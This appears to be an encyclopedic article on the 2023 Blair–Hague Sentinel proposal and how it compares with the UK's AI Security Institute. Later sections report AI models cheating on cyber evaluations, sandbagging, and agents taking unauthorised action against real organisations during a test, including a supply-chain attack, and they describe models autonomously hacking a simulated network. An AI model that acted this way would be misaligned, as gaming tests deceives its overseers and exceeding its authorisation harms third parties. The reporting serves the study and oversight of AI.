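# Sentinel: the Tony Blair Institute's 2023 proposal for a UK national AI safety laboratory

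## The Blair–Hague report and its case for a public AI laboratory

Sentinel was the placeholder name for a British national laboratory that would test, understand and control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, proposed it in *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), which the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) published on 13 June 2023. The report asked the government to fund a public laboratory whose research would guide a British regulator of AI and, within five years, an international one. TBI is a policy institute and consultancy that Blair founded in 2016.

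No British government has set up a body called Sentinel. Two months before the report came out, ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million in funding. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

### From the February report to the June report

Blair and Hague signed the foreword, but the title page credits the text to four authors, Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth, with seven contributors. Macon-Cooney was TBI's chief policy strategist. Phillips was a neuroscientist who had worked in the prime minister's office as Boris Johnson's adviser on science and technology, according to the introduction to Statecraft's interview with him, *How to Build the British ARPA*. Some of the report's evidence comes from Phillips's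 own work. The footnote on Britain's reliance on Google DeepMind, for instance, cites an essay he wrote with Paul Nightingale.

Phillips had also co-written the report from which this one grew, *A New National Purpose: Innovation Can Power the Future of Britain*, which has the same main title. In that report, published on 22 February 2023, Blair and Hague (2023) argued that the country would decline unless the government rebuilt itself around science and technology as a "strategic state". Much of the report concerned research funding, procurement, pensions and biotechnology. On AI, they wrote that the best researchers had gathered inside American-owned companies and that the state lacked the expertise to provide democratic oversight. They thought scattered academic groups could no longer compete because progress now took engineers, computing power and billions of pounds. The main AI measure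 in their February summary was a state-led programme to build general-purpose systems for public services. The June report used much the same analysis to propose a laboratory that would examine systems built by others.

One member of the team recalled in a forum post, *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, that they were thinking about a sequel devoted to AI as soon as the February report was out. In March 2023 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-4, which Blair and Hague took as a sign that laboratories abroad were pulling ahead. Britain's strength in AI lay largely in one company, Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023), in Times Higher Education, led with this dependence and noted that DeepMind had produced the vast majority of the top AI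 papers by UK-based researchers in 2020.

The Independent's *UK should set up ‘national lab’ to become world leader in AI* reported the proposal with little comment. It also covered remarks that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had made at London Tech Week, and his ambition to make Britain the home of AI regulation. The two former party leaders were therefore addressing a government that was already partly receptive to their case.

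### The argument for research capacity inside the state

The argument in Blair and Hague's chapter on safe AI can be put in order, though they did not set it out step by step. It begins with competition. American technology companies do most of the research on frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Blair and Hague concede that many of these companies have behaved very responsibly, but argue that a government cannot count on this continuing, because competing firms have reason to put safety second. They give no examples or figures to support this. Their argument would work just as well with the weaker claim that the public should not have to rely on the good conduct of firms that nobody outside can check.

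Blair and Hague also say that companies in control of advanced AI could become more powerful than any private organisation in history, and perhaps more powerful than the state. Present conditions support only part of this forecast. Eleanor Shearer and Matt Davies, in the journal *Renewal*, describe how advanced models depend on the infrastructure of a few large firms, which also steer research through venture capital and sponsorship. This is evidence of dependence on those firms, but it does not show that a firm could become more powerful than a state. The proposed laboratory is also a poor fit for the concern about corporate power, since studying models does little to change who owns the computers. Blair and Hague address ownership elsewhere in the report, where they ask for ten times as many AI chips in the planned public research facility.

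Blair and Hague base their case mainly on the claim that a government cannot effectively regulate what it neither understands nor can predict. As evidence, they write that official advisers overlooked both the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and its use in such models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. Governments can regulate medicines and aircraft that they could not design themselves because their regulators employ people who can read a clinical trial or a stress test, and they work with settled methods. Such methods did not exist for AI in 2023. Blair and Hague point out that researchers kept discovering new abilities in models already in use, so an official's understanding would go out of date unless somebody kept updating it through experiments.

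Blair and Hague write that only a small pool of specialists have the experience to run the experiments, and that they are mostly in private laboratories and "definitely not in the Whitehall system". This description of the labour market was fair. In a conference talk that November, Whitaker (2023) cited a study in *Science* that put 70 per cent of people with AI doctorates in industry. Blair and Hague conclude that the state needs its own research capacity, under democratic control, both to regulate the companies and to balance their power.

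A government can acquire knowledge without building a laboratory, most cheaply by hiring advisers. Blair and Hague ask for plenty of advice, including year-long "tours of duty" in government for technical experts from industry. They want a laboratory as well because they worry about conflicts of interest. If nearly everyone who understands frontier models works for a company that makes them, ministers end up seeking advice on regulation from the people they would regulate. The worry is sound, but their plan does not resolve it. They would dissolve the AI Council, the government's advisory committee, and give priority to input from leading technology companies. They also suggest that the head of an industry laboratory might run Sentinel. Moving to the public payroll does not remove a scientist's loyalty to a former employer or hope of returning there. The better argument for a laboratory is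 that its staff can test models themselves and learn things the companies have not disclosed.

Universities could run tests too. Blair and Hague want more AI doctorates and better stipends, but they reject sole reliance on senior professors, many of whom, they suggest, built their reputations before current methods became popular. To show that publicly funded laboratories can do first-rate research, they cite Mila, the Montreal institute under Yoshua Bengio, which a footnote ranks 22nd in the world for highly cited AI papers. But Mila has close ties to Montreal's universities, so the example counts against their doubts about academics. Citations are also a poor guide to whether an institute could examine a company's unreleased model. That takes tight security, the company's consent or a legal power, and staff who will drop their own projects when a new model arrives. An ordinary department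 would struggle to offer these, though a government could perhaps write them into a contract with a university.

Compulsory outside audits are a more serious alternative to a public laboratory. The law could require each developer to pay an independent firm to test its models, much as companies pay for an audit of their accounts. But auditors need an agreed test, and in 2023 there was none. Blair and Hague acknowledged that some early evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) existed, but thought working out the right ones was still a research problem. Auditors paid by the developers they test also have a reason to prefer easy tests, so someone without a stake in the results has to devise the tests and check the auditors. Blair and Hague treated private auditing as a complement to Sentinel, and expected public contracts to start a British market in it.

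Nathan Benaich, an investor who sat on the launch panel with Macon-Cooney, preferred to build on the existing system. In Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain*, he praised the government for identifying specific harms and giving powers to existing regulators. He also complained that nobody had shown how current systems could lead to a machine that tries to destroy the world. His approach suits harms within one regulator's field, such as those caused by a faulty diagnostic tool, better than those from a general-purpose model. No single regulator is responsible for such a model, and its makers do not know everything it can do.

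The premises therefore support a permanent public team with the skill, computing power and access to test frontier models, and with no commercial interest in the results. They do not establish that the state must also invent new kinds of AI or spend on DeepMind's scale, as Blair and Hague wanted. Later events give some support to the case for a testing team. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, report that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to the Mythos models of Anthropic, an American AI company. A part-time adviser would probably not have been given that access. But Anthropic chose to grant it, and Britain's closeness to Washington may have mattered as much as the skill of AISI's scientists.

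### The dispute over the Alan Turing Institute

Britain already had a public institute for AI. The Alan Turing Institute opened in 2015 at the British Library in London, with a group of universities as partners and the government as its main funder. Its March 2023 strategy, *Turing 2.0*, described it as the national institute for data science and AI. Three months later, Blair and Hague wrote that the institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge". They wanted the government to wind down the institute's AI work and move the money to Sentinel. The institute could then concentrate on digital twins, computer models that mirror a physical object or system. They ruled out reform from within because they thought too many of the staff would have to change.

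Blair and Hague gave thin evidence for so drastic a step. They complained that the Alan Turing Institute's recent strategy hardly mentioned large language models, but in the same sentence they made the same complaint about the University of Cambridge and the government. They cited one earlier critique, from a section of the Royal Statistical Society. Martin Goodson, then of that society, had called the institute "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK", as quoted in *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025). Their best point was that Mila and EleutherAI, a group that develops open-source models, had both made progress on low budgets. But money still mattered, and the government had set aside £42 million for the institute's first five years, while DeepMind, by Blair and Hague's own figure, had been spending about £1 billion a year. Ministers had also founded the institute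 to promote research on algorithms and the use of data science, not to compete with DeepMind.

Sir Adrian Smith, director of the Alan Turing Institute, told Times Higher Education that the comments were "ill-informed" and that TBI had not sought a wide range of opinions. The report's acknowledgements thank eighteen people. Three worked at DeepMind, which is odd given that the report warns against dependence on the company. Five worked at other technology companies or investment firms, including Benaich. Three more came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and others from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and research centres at Oxford and Cambridge. Nobody is listed as affiliated with the Turing or a university computing department. Smith was wrong if he meant that TBI had consulted no outsiders, but he had a point about the Turing, although the list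 does not show whom TBI approached without success.

Smith's defence was also incomplete. He responded to the charge that the institute had missed modern AI by citing its partnerships with industry and the public sector, and in the same statement he asked the government for significant investment in AI research.

The government did not carry out the proposal. In 2024 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, agreed a package of £100 million over five years for the Alan Turing Institute, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'*. That comes to £20 million a year, a fiftieth of DeepMind's old budget, so redirecting all of it would have covered only a small part of what Blair and Hague had in mind. An independent panel that year saw clear value in the institute's work but thought that its governance held it back, as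 Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (2024) reported. By the end of 2024 management had opened a redundancy consultation affecting about 140 of 440 staff, and 93 employees had written to the board expressing no confidence in the institute's leaders.

Ministers pushed the Alan Turing Institute towards defence. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in a letter quoted in UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up, says think tank* (2025) that defence and national security should form a core of the institute's activities. The following month he warned that the government might review the institute's long-term funding. Jean Innes, who had succeeded Smith, announced her departure in September. Some academics disliked the new direction. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news*, Harin Sellahewa, a professor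 of computing at the University of Buckingham, doubted that an institute confined largely to defence could make a lasting impact on the most pressing social problems.

A further review, published by UKRI in April 2026, found clear evidence of scientific excellence but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The reviewers recommended a single mission built around national resilience, security and defence. Their findings support the complaint that the institute was underperforming, but they fault its lack of a clear purpose, whereas the 2023 complaint was that its science was outdated.

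Critics also disagree about what caused the institute's problems. Chalmers (2025), in UnHerd, blames the coalition government of 2010–15 for outsourcing science policy to universities, research councils and other vested interests instead of building a national capability. *Ten years of Turing* (2025), the slides of an insider's talk, also faults the original set-up, but adds that signals from government undermined the institute's independence. A new laboratory with its own staff would avoid the problem if the cause was university control, but a laboratory closer to government would be more exposed to it if the cause was ministers. Kyle's letters show how readily a minister can press a nominally independent charity to change course.

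George Williamson, who had run the government unit that makes equipment for the intelligence agencies, took over the Alan Turing Institute in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that he made national resilience the institute's main focus and said it could not match the big AI companies' budgets. He suggested it might instead build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups, and said he had seen no convincing evidence for the odds that some in the industry put on AI wiping out humanity. At the end of November 2026, a review found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

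## What Sentinel would do and how it would be run

Blair and Hague gave the laboratory three objectives. Sentinel would examine the most capable AI systems and find ways to control them, developing regulation in the process. It would keep Britain and its partners close to the frontier in their understanding of AI. It would also fund alternatives to large language models that people could interpret and control more easily. The core of this work would take place in a physical public-sector laboratory with strong links to private companies.

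### Testing, forecasting and inventing

Sentinel's first job would be to choose among existing evaluations and write new ones. Its staff would also work on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and on ways to contain a dangerous system. It makes sense to devise regulation alongside this research because some rules depend on it. Blair and Hague, for example, list the creation of chemical nerve agents among the possible misuses of AI, and a rule against models that help with this would have little effect until someone can measure how much a model helps.

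Some of the evaluations would have to stay secret. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, so a published test and its answers can end up in the next model's training data. That model may then score well from memory, or it may have learned to behave well only on the test. But outside scientists cannot check whether a secret test is any good, and a company with a poor result cannot easily dispute it. Sentinel could perhaps publish its methods and withhold the specific questions. It would also have to run the secret tests itself, because a company that ran them would see the questions. In one passage, however, Blair and Hague have companies conduct Sentinel's evaluations before selling to governments.

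Blair and Hague gave forecasting as their example of how Sentinel could use its knowledge of the frontier. The laboratory could assess when "advanced super-intelligent capabilities", abilities well beyond those of people, were likely to arrive "within a two-year window", and could help to coordinate a slowdown. The wording is imprecise, but it most likely means that Sentinel would warn governments once it thought such systems were probably no more than two years away. Elsewhere, though, Blair and Hague write that nobody can precisely predict AI's progress over the coming years, and they want ministers to rehearse several possible futures instead of relying on one forecast.

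An early warning doesn't need to be as precise as a predicted date. Sentinel could base one on test results and on what it knew of companies' training runs, and the report separately proposes that developers disclose the largest runs. But the forecasters would have no precedent to go by, and a false alarm might make people less likely to trust their next warning. Sentinel would also have no power to order a slowdown.

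Funding other kinds of AI was partly a hedge. A large language model depends on billions of numbers learned in training, not written by hand, so even its makers struggle to explain what it does. Blair and Hague worried that companies would concentrate on whatever sold best, and that the state would repeat an earlier mistake. They do not say which mistake, but elsewhere they recall that neural networks, the basis of modern AI, were out of favour until about 2013, particularly in Britain. They wanted Sentinel to look for algorithms that people could interpret and that might match language models "if scaled". Their history of the field suggests this could be expensive. Neural networks made little progress for decades and took off when researchers ran them on powerful graphics chips and private investors followed, so an alternative might also look unimpressive until somebody paid to run it at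 scale.

### From a company's model to official advice

Blair and Hague only outline how Sentinel would handle a model. A company would pledge to give Sentinel "the codes and other details" of its models. They do not define the phrase, and it matters whether it includes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Testers can find out much of what a model will do by sending it questions over an ordinary connection, but they need the weights to study its internal workings. Anybody who holds the weights can also run the model without the company's help, so a developer might happily let testers question its model and still refuse to hand over the weights.

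Sentinel's staff would then run their public and secret evaluations, look for explanations of the results, and try out controls. The findings would inform advice on regulation and, in the early years, efforts to improve practice at the leading companies. If the tests showed that an unreleased model gave dangerous help to a novice chemist, Sentinel could tell the company and the government. Blair and Hague do not explain whether the company would have to wait for the results before releasing the model, how long the tests might take, or who could see an unfavourable finding. The company could release the model anyway as long as participation rested on a pledge, but Blair and Hague hoped that international law would later make membership and testing compulsory for the biggest developers.

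In the meantime, the main incentive for companies to take part was public data, which the state might provide "where appropriate" for training new models. Developers would probably value it, since public bodies hold records that nobody else has. But a company that submitted its model for safety testing would then receive data for training a more capable one. If Sentinel had any say over who got the data, it would also be trading favours with the companies it examined.

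### Money and computing power

Blair and Hague set four conditions, which they called red lines, and thought Sentinel would probably fail if the government did not meet even one of them. The first was enough money to work at the cutting edge and the freedom to form partnerships with companies quickly. They wrote that it was "better not to fund something at all" than to fund it at a level that left it globally irrelevant.

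The proposal included no budget for Sentinel. For reference, it gave DeepMind's budget, about £1 billion a year before "its merger with Google", on the assumption that most of this went on salaries and compute, the computing power used to train and run models. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) supports the figure, putting administration expenses at £1,010 million in 2022, down from £1,254 million the year before. Staff costs were nearly $731 million in 2022, roughly three-fifths of the total, according to The Decoder's *DeepMind's 2022 financials reveal 39% cut in staff costs, 40% profit decrease* (2023). Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, so the 2023 merger was an internal reorganisation that combined DeepMind's teams with those of Google Brain, another Google research group. DeepMind's spending rose by more than a third that year, to £1,391 million, according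 to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), so a laboratory funded at the 2022 level would already have had a smaller budget than DeepMind.

The taskforce's entire £100 million would have covered about five weeks of DeepMind's spending. Blair and Hague estimated that the state invested £200 million to £300 million a year in AI, so a Sentinel on DeepMind's scale would have cost three to five times that amount. They accepted that AI and science needed very large sums, which they compared with the cost of HS2, the high-speed railway. They wanted the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, to receive at least £2 billion a year, but they gave no similar figure for Sentinel. This makes their warning about underfunding hard to apply, because a minister who could find £300 million a year would not know whether that was enough to go ahead.

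The warning is also too sweeping. It makes sense for a laboratory that has to train language models that rival the best, because a much smaller model may reveal little about what the largest can do. Testing existing models costs far less because their developers have already paid for the training. Half the ideal budget would still fund some useful tests, and a small skilled team with good access may find a dangerous ability that the developers missed.

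The report's example of a successful public laboratory is Mila, which ranked well in a citation analysis that one of the report's authors carried out with Zeta Alpha, an AI analytics company. Blair and Hague admit that such measures have "significant limitations", but they were impressed that Mila had done so well on a relatively small budget. If a public laboratory can do first-rate research that cheaply, Sentinel did not need anything like £1 billion a year. But Mila was a suitable model only if Sentinel concentrated on ideas and tests and left the training of frontier models to companies.

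The figures for computing power raise a similar difficulty. The government planned a national research facility with 3,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Blair and Hague said this was a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train one model, and recommended 30,000, enough to match that single training run. They did not reserve any of the chips for Sentinel, and researchers and start-ups were also to use the facility. They estimated that the compute behind leading models was doubling about every six months. At that rate, a tenfold increase covers about twenty months of growth, which may be why they asked for regular reviews of the facility's size. Even a modest share of 30,000 chips would be very useful for testing finished models, but much less useful for training new ones to compete with them.

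### Freedom, leadership and security

The second red line was that Sentinel should have freedom of action like ARIA's, to protect it from ordinary government procedures, especially in hiring and spending. Blair and Hague particularly objected to Treasury business cases, which they thought required officials to know in advance what a research project would discover. Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, ministers may direct ARIA only in the interests of national security and may not dissolve it for ten years. The agency may also give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure.

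The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drew up with ARIA, lets the agency choose its own projects and control what it announces and when. ARIA had to clear only one business case with the Treasury for its whole first multi-year settlement. For ten years it may also pay 24 senior staff above the level at which salaries normally need Treasury approval.

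These terms would have suited Sentinel less well. A laboratory that tests new models and advises a regulator can't choose its subjects the way a research funder can. The 24 exempt salaries would do little to help it compete with DeepMind for staff. Control over announcements would be valuable, since ministers seeking a company's investment might not welcome a bad result for its model. But the exception for national security could undo much of this protection. Nearly everything in a laboratory for dangerous models touches on national security, so a minister could direct most of its work under this exception. The law firm Mills & Reeve noted that such powers in the bill that created ARIA could compromise even that agency's independence.

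The ten-year guarantee would make it harder for ministers to close Sentinel if it fell behind, as Blair and Hague thought the Alan Turing Institute had.

Freedom of this kind also reduces scrutiny. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request official records. Research Professional News (2021) reported a peer's warning that the exemption would "engender mistrust", and the government's defence that such requests were the wrong way to scrutinise an agency with so few staff. That defence would not apply to a laboratory close to DeepMind's size. ARIA must still release environmental information, and Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) mocked it for claiming that some environmental information was not environmental. Sentinel would have needed more trust than ARIA does, because its most important tests would be secret. Giving a committee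 of MPs the right to see the results in private might have answered part of the objection.

Blair and Hague also insisted on a technical expert as leader, perhaps the head of a company's frontier laboratory. They believed that a "business-as-usual public lab" would fail as others had, and cited Sir Paul Nurse's review of the British research system. A director who had run a frontier laboratory could judge which experiments were worth the money and recruit good colleagues more easily. Such a director might still have divided loyalties, but ARIA's legislation suggests some safeguards. It limits a chief executive to two terms of up to five years each and lets ministers make rules about conflicts of interest. Similar rules for Sentinel could have kept a director out of any test of a former employer's models.

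The last red line was a high level of information security, both to keep dangerous models from hostile actors and to contain dangerous systems during tests. Blair and Hague had a recent example of a leak in LLaMA, a language model made by Meta. After it leaked in 2023, researchers at Stanford University built a model resembling OpenAI's older GPT-3 for $600. Nobody can recall a model once copies are in circulation, and Sentinel would have been an unusually tempting target because it would have held the models of several rival companies. Containment requires different precautions, such as cutting the test computers off from outside networks. All these measures take time, and security vetting in particular would slow down the quick hiring that ARIA's freedoms were supposed to allow. It might also rule out some of the foreign scientists Sentinel hoped to attract.

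### Whether a safety laboratory should invent new AI

Sentinel would assess the frontier of AI but not push it further "absent safety improvements". It would also invent algorithms with capabilities similar to those of language models. These aims are compatible in principle, because the quoted condition allows advances that come with better safety. Blair and Hague do not say how large the safety improvement would have to be, or who would judge it.

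Companies would have little reason to adopt a new algorithm that was weaker than existing language models or much more expensive to run. A stronger algorithm would advance the frontier, and once the method was public, any developer could scale it up, perhaps without the features that made it controllable. The plan works in the fairly narrow case where the algorithm is about as capable as its rivals and clearly safer, and where regulators or large customers press companies to switch. Interpretability research carries a milder risk of advancing the frontier, because understanding why a model succeeds may help people build a better one.

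One can reply that companies will advance the frontier anyway, so a small public contribution would change little, while a safer kind of AI could be very valuable. This is a reasonable defence of a small programme, but it is harder to make for a laboratory with DeepMind's budget.

A laboratory that both invented and tested AI systems would also have a conflict of interest. It would have a stake in finding fault with the language models it hoped to replace, and it would have to examine its own inventions. The simplest remedy is to give the two jobs to different bodies. ARIA, for instance, has a programme called Safeguarded AI, for which it listed a £1 million funding competition (ARIA, 2025). If another funder paid for the alternatives, Sentinel could test them on the same terms as any company's model.

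### Foreign members and dangerous models

Blair and Hague compared Sentinel loosely to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and hoped that it would grow into an international network. Britain would start alone and then invite its allies to join, much as the European Union lets outside countries join its Horizon Europe research programme, but Britain would not charge them a premium. Members could expect to share knowledge and exchange staff. Sharing a model that helps people to make nerve agents would be riskier than sharing CERN's physics results, which are of little use to a hostile state, and each new member would add to the number of people who might leak the model.

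Openness could also lead developers to withhold their models from Sentinel. A developer would want to know who else could access its weights before sharing them, and might refuse if the laboratory employed visiting scientists from a dozen governments. Members denied access to the models would also have reason to complain, since they would have to rely on secret tests of systems they had never seen.

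Sentinel could have eased the conflict by publishing its methods, giving its findings to member governments in confidence, and restricting the weights and secret questions to a few vetted staff. The ARIA model already includes a similar rule, since DSIT expects the agency to check whether collaborators might pass sensitive technology to a hostile state.

AISI has managed some of both. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it convened more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel nominated by over thirty governments. But those experts contributed to a published review of the science, which they could do without holding a dangerous model. Anthropic gave AISI, and no other foreign body, early access to its Mythos models, so allies who joined Sentinel hoping to examine frontier models themselves might well have had to settle for reading its findings.

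## How the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute compare with Sentinel

Ministers announced the taskforce in April 2023, before the Blair–Hague report came out in June, so the report cannot have prompted its creation. The report might still have influenced the form the taskforce took when the government turned it into AISI that November.

Blair and Hague knew about the taskforce and did not regard it as a version of Sentinel, which they proposed as an additional body. They wanted the taskforce to work in two phases, under a lead who reported to the prime minister, with more money and freedom from Treasury procedures. AISI grew out of the taskforce, which they had wanted to exist alongside Sentinel.

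### Whether the report influenced ministers

Phillips (2023), one of the report's lead authors, did not claim credit for it when he wrote about the taskforce in *Mind games*, a Spectator article that October. He attributed the taskforce to the government's concern over the speed of progress in AI, and said it followed the model of Kate Bingham's Vaccine Taskforce, set up during the Covid pandemic. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented AISI as the next step after the taskforce and that November's international summit on AI safety. Three years later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, credited Rishi Sunak with establishing the institute, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

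None of these accounts shows that the report changed a minister's mind. They are only weak evidence that it did not, because politicians seldom thank think tanks. The timing and the resemblance between Sentinel and AISI are consistent with influence, but a simpler explanation is that officials and TBI may have reached similar conclusions because they had listened to the same people. Phillips recalled that his team in Downing Street often spoke to AI researchers and grew increasingly concerned about what they heard. If TBI did influence the April 2023 decision, it must have done so through the February report, which came out early enough.

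### Money, staff and independence

AISI resembles Sentinel most in its testing and differs most in its legal position and in what it does about new kinds of AI.

| Feature | Sentinel as proposed | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | No figure; DeepMind's £1 billion a year as a reference | £100 million for the original taskforce; later funding shared with other programmes |
| Staff | No number | More than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 |
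| Pay and hiring | Freedoms like ARIA's | Part of central government, outside ARIA's Act |
| Leadership | A technical expert, perhaps from a company's frontier laboratory | Directors, with a separate chief scientist |
| Legal status | A public laboratory that would guide a regulator | A research body with no regulatory powers |
| Compute | No reserved share of the 30,000 public chips | Mostly needed for long tests of models that companies have trained |
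| Security | Strict secrecy and containment | Tighter since an incident during testing in 2026 |
| Access to models | By pledge at first, later compulsory | Voluntary, and interrupted in 2026 |
| Evaluations | Some public, some secret | Public tools and findings; some methods undisclosed |
| Interpretability and alignment | Central to its research | In-house research and a grant programme |
| Alternative kinds of AI | A search for more controllable algorithms | No comparable programme |

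The latest official funding figures cover much more than AISI and do not separate out its share. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government announced another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Even the full £700 million would have been only about half of what DeepMind spent in 2023, so AISI has never had the budget that Blair and Hague had in mind.

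The Tony Blair Institute had warned that an underfunded laboratory would be irrelevant, but this seems to have been wrong. In April 2026 ministers wrote to business leaders about the cyber risks from new AI models. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) cited AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber attack than any model AISI had tested before. A laboratory can evidently be useful to a government even if it cannot build a rival to Mythos.

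Recruitment also went better than Blair and Hague might have expected of a body inside Whitehall. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, as well as leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. These numbers are old, and small compared with a company's research staff, but they show that a government team could attract specialists without a law like ARIA's.

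AISI has divided the job that Blair and Hague wanted to give to one technical expert. Ian Hogarth led the taskforce, Geoffrey Irving became AISI's chief scientist, and Jade Leung became its chief technology officer. Leung was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became AISI's vice-chair. The institute's leadership has changed a lot in three years. Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025, and by November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

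AISI's legal position is weaker than the one Blair and Hague wanted for Sentinel. It has no equivalent of ARIA's ten-year guarantee, and a prime minister can move it between parts of government. ControlAI, a campaign group, says the government has promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. But because AISI is part of government, it is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, from which ARIA is exempt. This gives some protection against excessive secrecy, although officials can still withhold material on national security grounds.

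### What AISI studies

In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed four subjects for early evaluations: help a model might give to criminals or weapon-makers, its effects on society, the strength of its safeguards, and abilities that might let it escape human control. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it put more weight on security and crime but kept escape from human control as a subject. In a letter about the institute that year, Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misused them.

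AISI has published many of its tools, including Inspect, its software for running evaluations, but says the sensitivity of its work prevents it from publishing the full scope of its methods and research aims. This is close to the mix of open and secret testing that Blair and Hague proposed, and it has the same drawback for outside scientists.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber skill. Its researchers have also tried ten ways of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Both problems make testing harder, because cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, and sandbagging can make it look less skilled, and so safer. AISI reads test transcripts as well as scores, and it has written software to help evaluators do so.

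AISI's public work has focused more on testing how models behave than on explaining how they work internally. Its research on what it calls white box control uses a model's internal workings to help control it. Other teams study whether models would sabotage safety research and whether one system can reliably monitor another. AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 the project announced grants for 60 pieces of research and said that new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million.

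The Alignment Project is AISI's nearest equivalent to Sentinel's search for other kinds of AI. AISI's plans in 2023 included "novel approaches to safer AI systems", but the examples were advice on good practice and studies of training data. Its later updates describe no attempt to invent a replacement for large language models. Without such an attempt, AISI avoids the conflict of interest that Sentinel would have had.

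### The December 2026 cyber test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks without harming anyone. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute built a series of harder ranges after April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security.

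The new range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls. Its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. This makes success more informative, because finding a planted weakness shows only that a model can find something a designer has hidden. AISI had three OpenAI models try to break in without human help, and switched off the safeguards that normally limit their use for hacking.

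GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a computing infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models carried out original security research to succeed. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of the two models' cyber abilities as "Critical".

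Twelve runs are enough to rule out luck on this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate there were below about 78 per cent, twelve successes in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, since all twelve used the same one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff would be a harder target, and a member of the public would have to get past the safeguards first.

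Even so, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol shows a large difference in ability between OpenAI's models that is hard to explain away. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, and its median run cost $168. A dozen attempts at the median price would cost about $2,000, excluding the salaries of the people who built the range. Public testers can therefore learn something important about a frontier model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. They do need to give each run enough computing power, because other AISI research found that a model given more of it during a test can solve harder tasks. A tester who stops too soon will underestimate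 the model.

Testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI) has itself caused harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or suppliers they rely on. It disclosed the incident and on 1 October described its security changes and the remaining work. Blair and Hague had made containment one of their four red lines. The incident suggests that they were right to, and that containing an agent able to attack networks is harder than securing a set of model weights.

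### How AISI lost access to new models

AISI depends on companies to give it access to their models. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, and later that year it examined new versions from Anthropic and OpenAI with its American counterpart. It has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind and begun a partnership with Microsoft. This arrangement resembles the first stage of Blair and Hague's plan, in which companies would pledge to take part.

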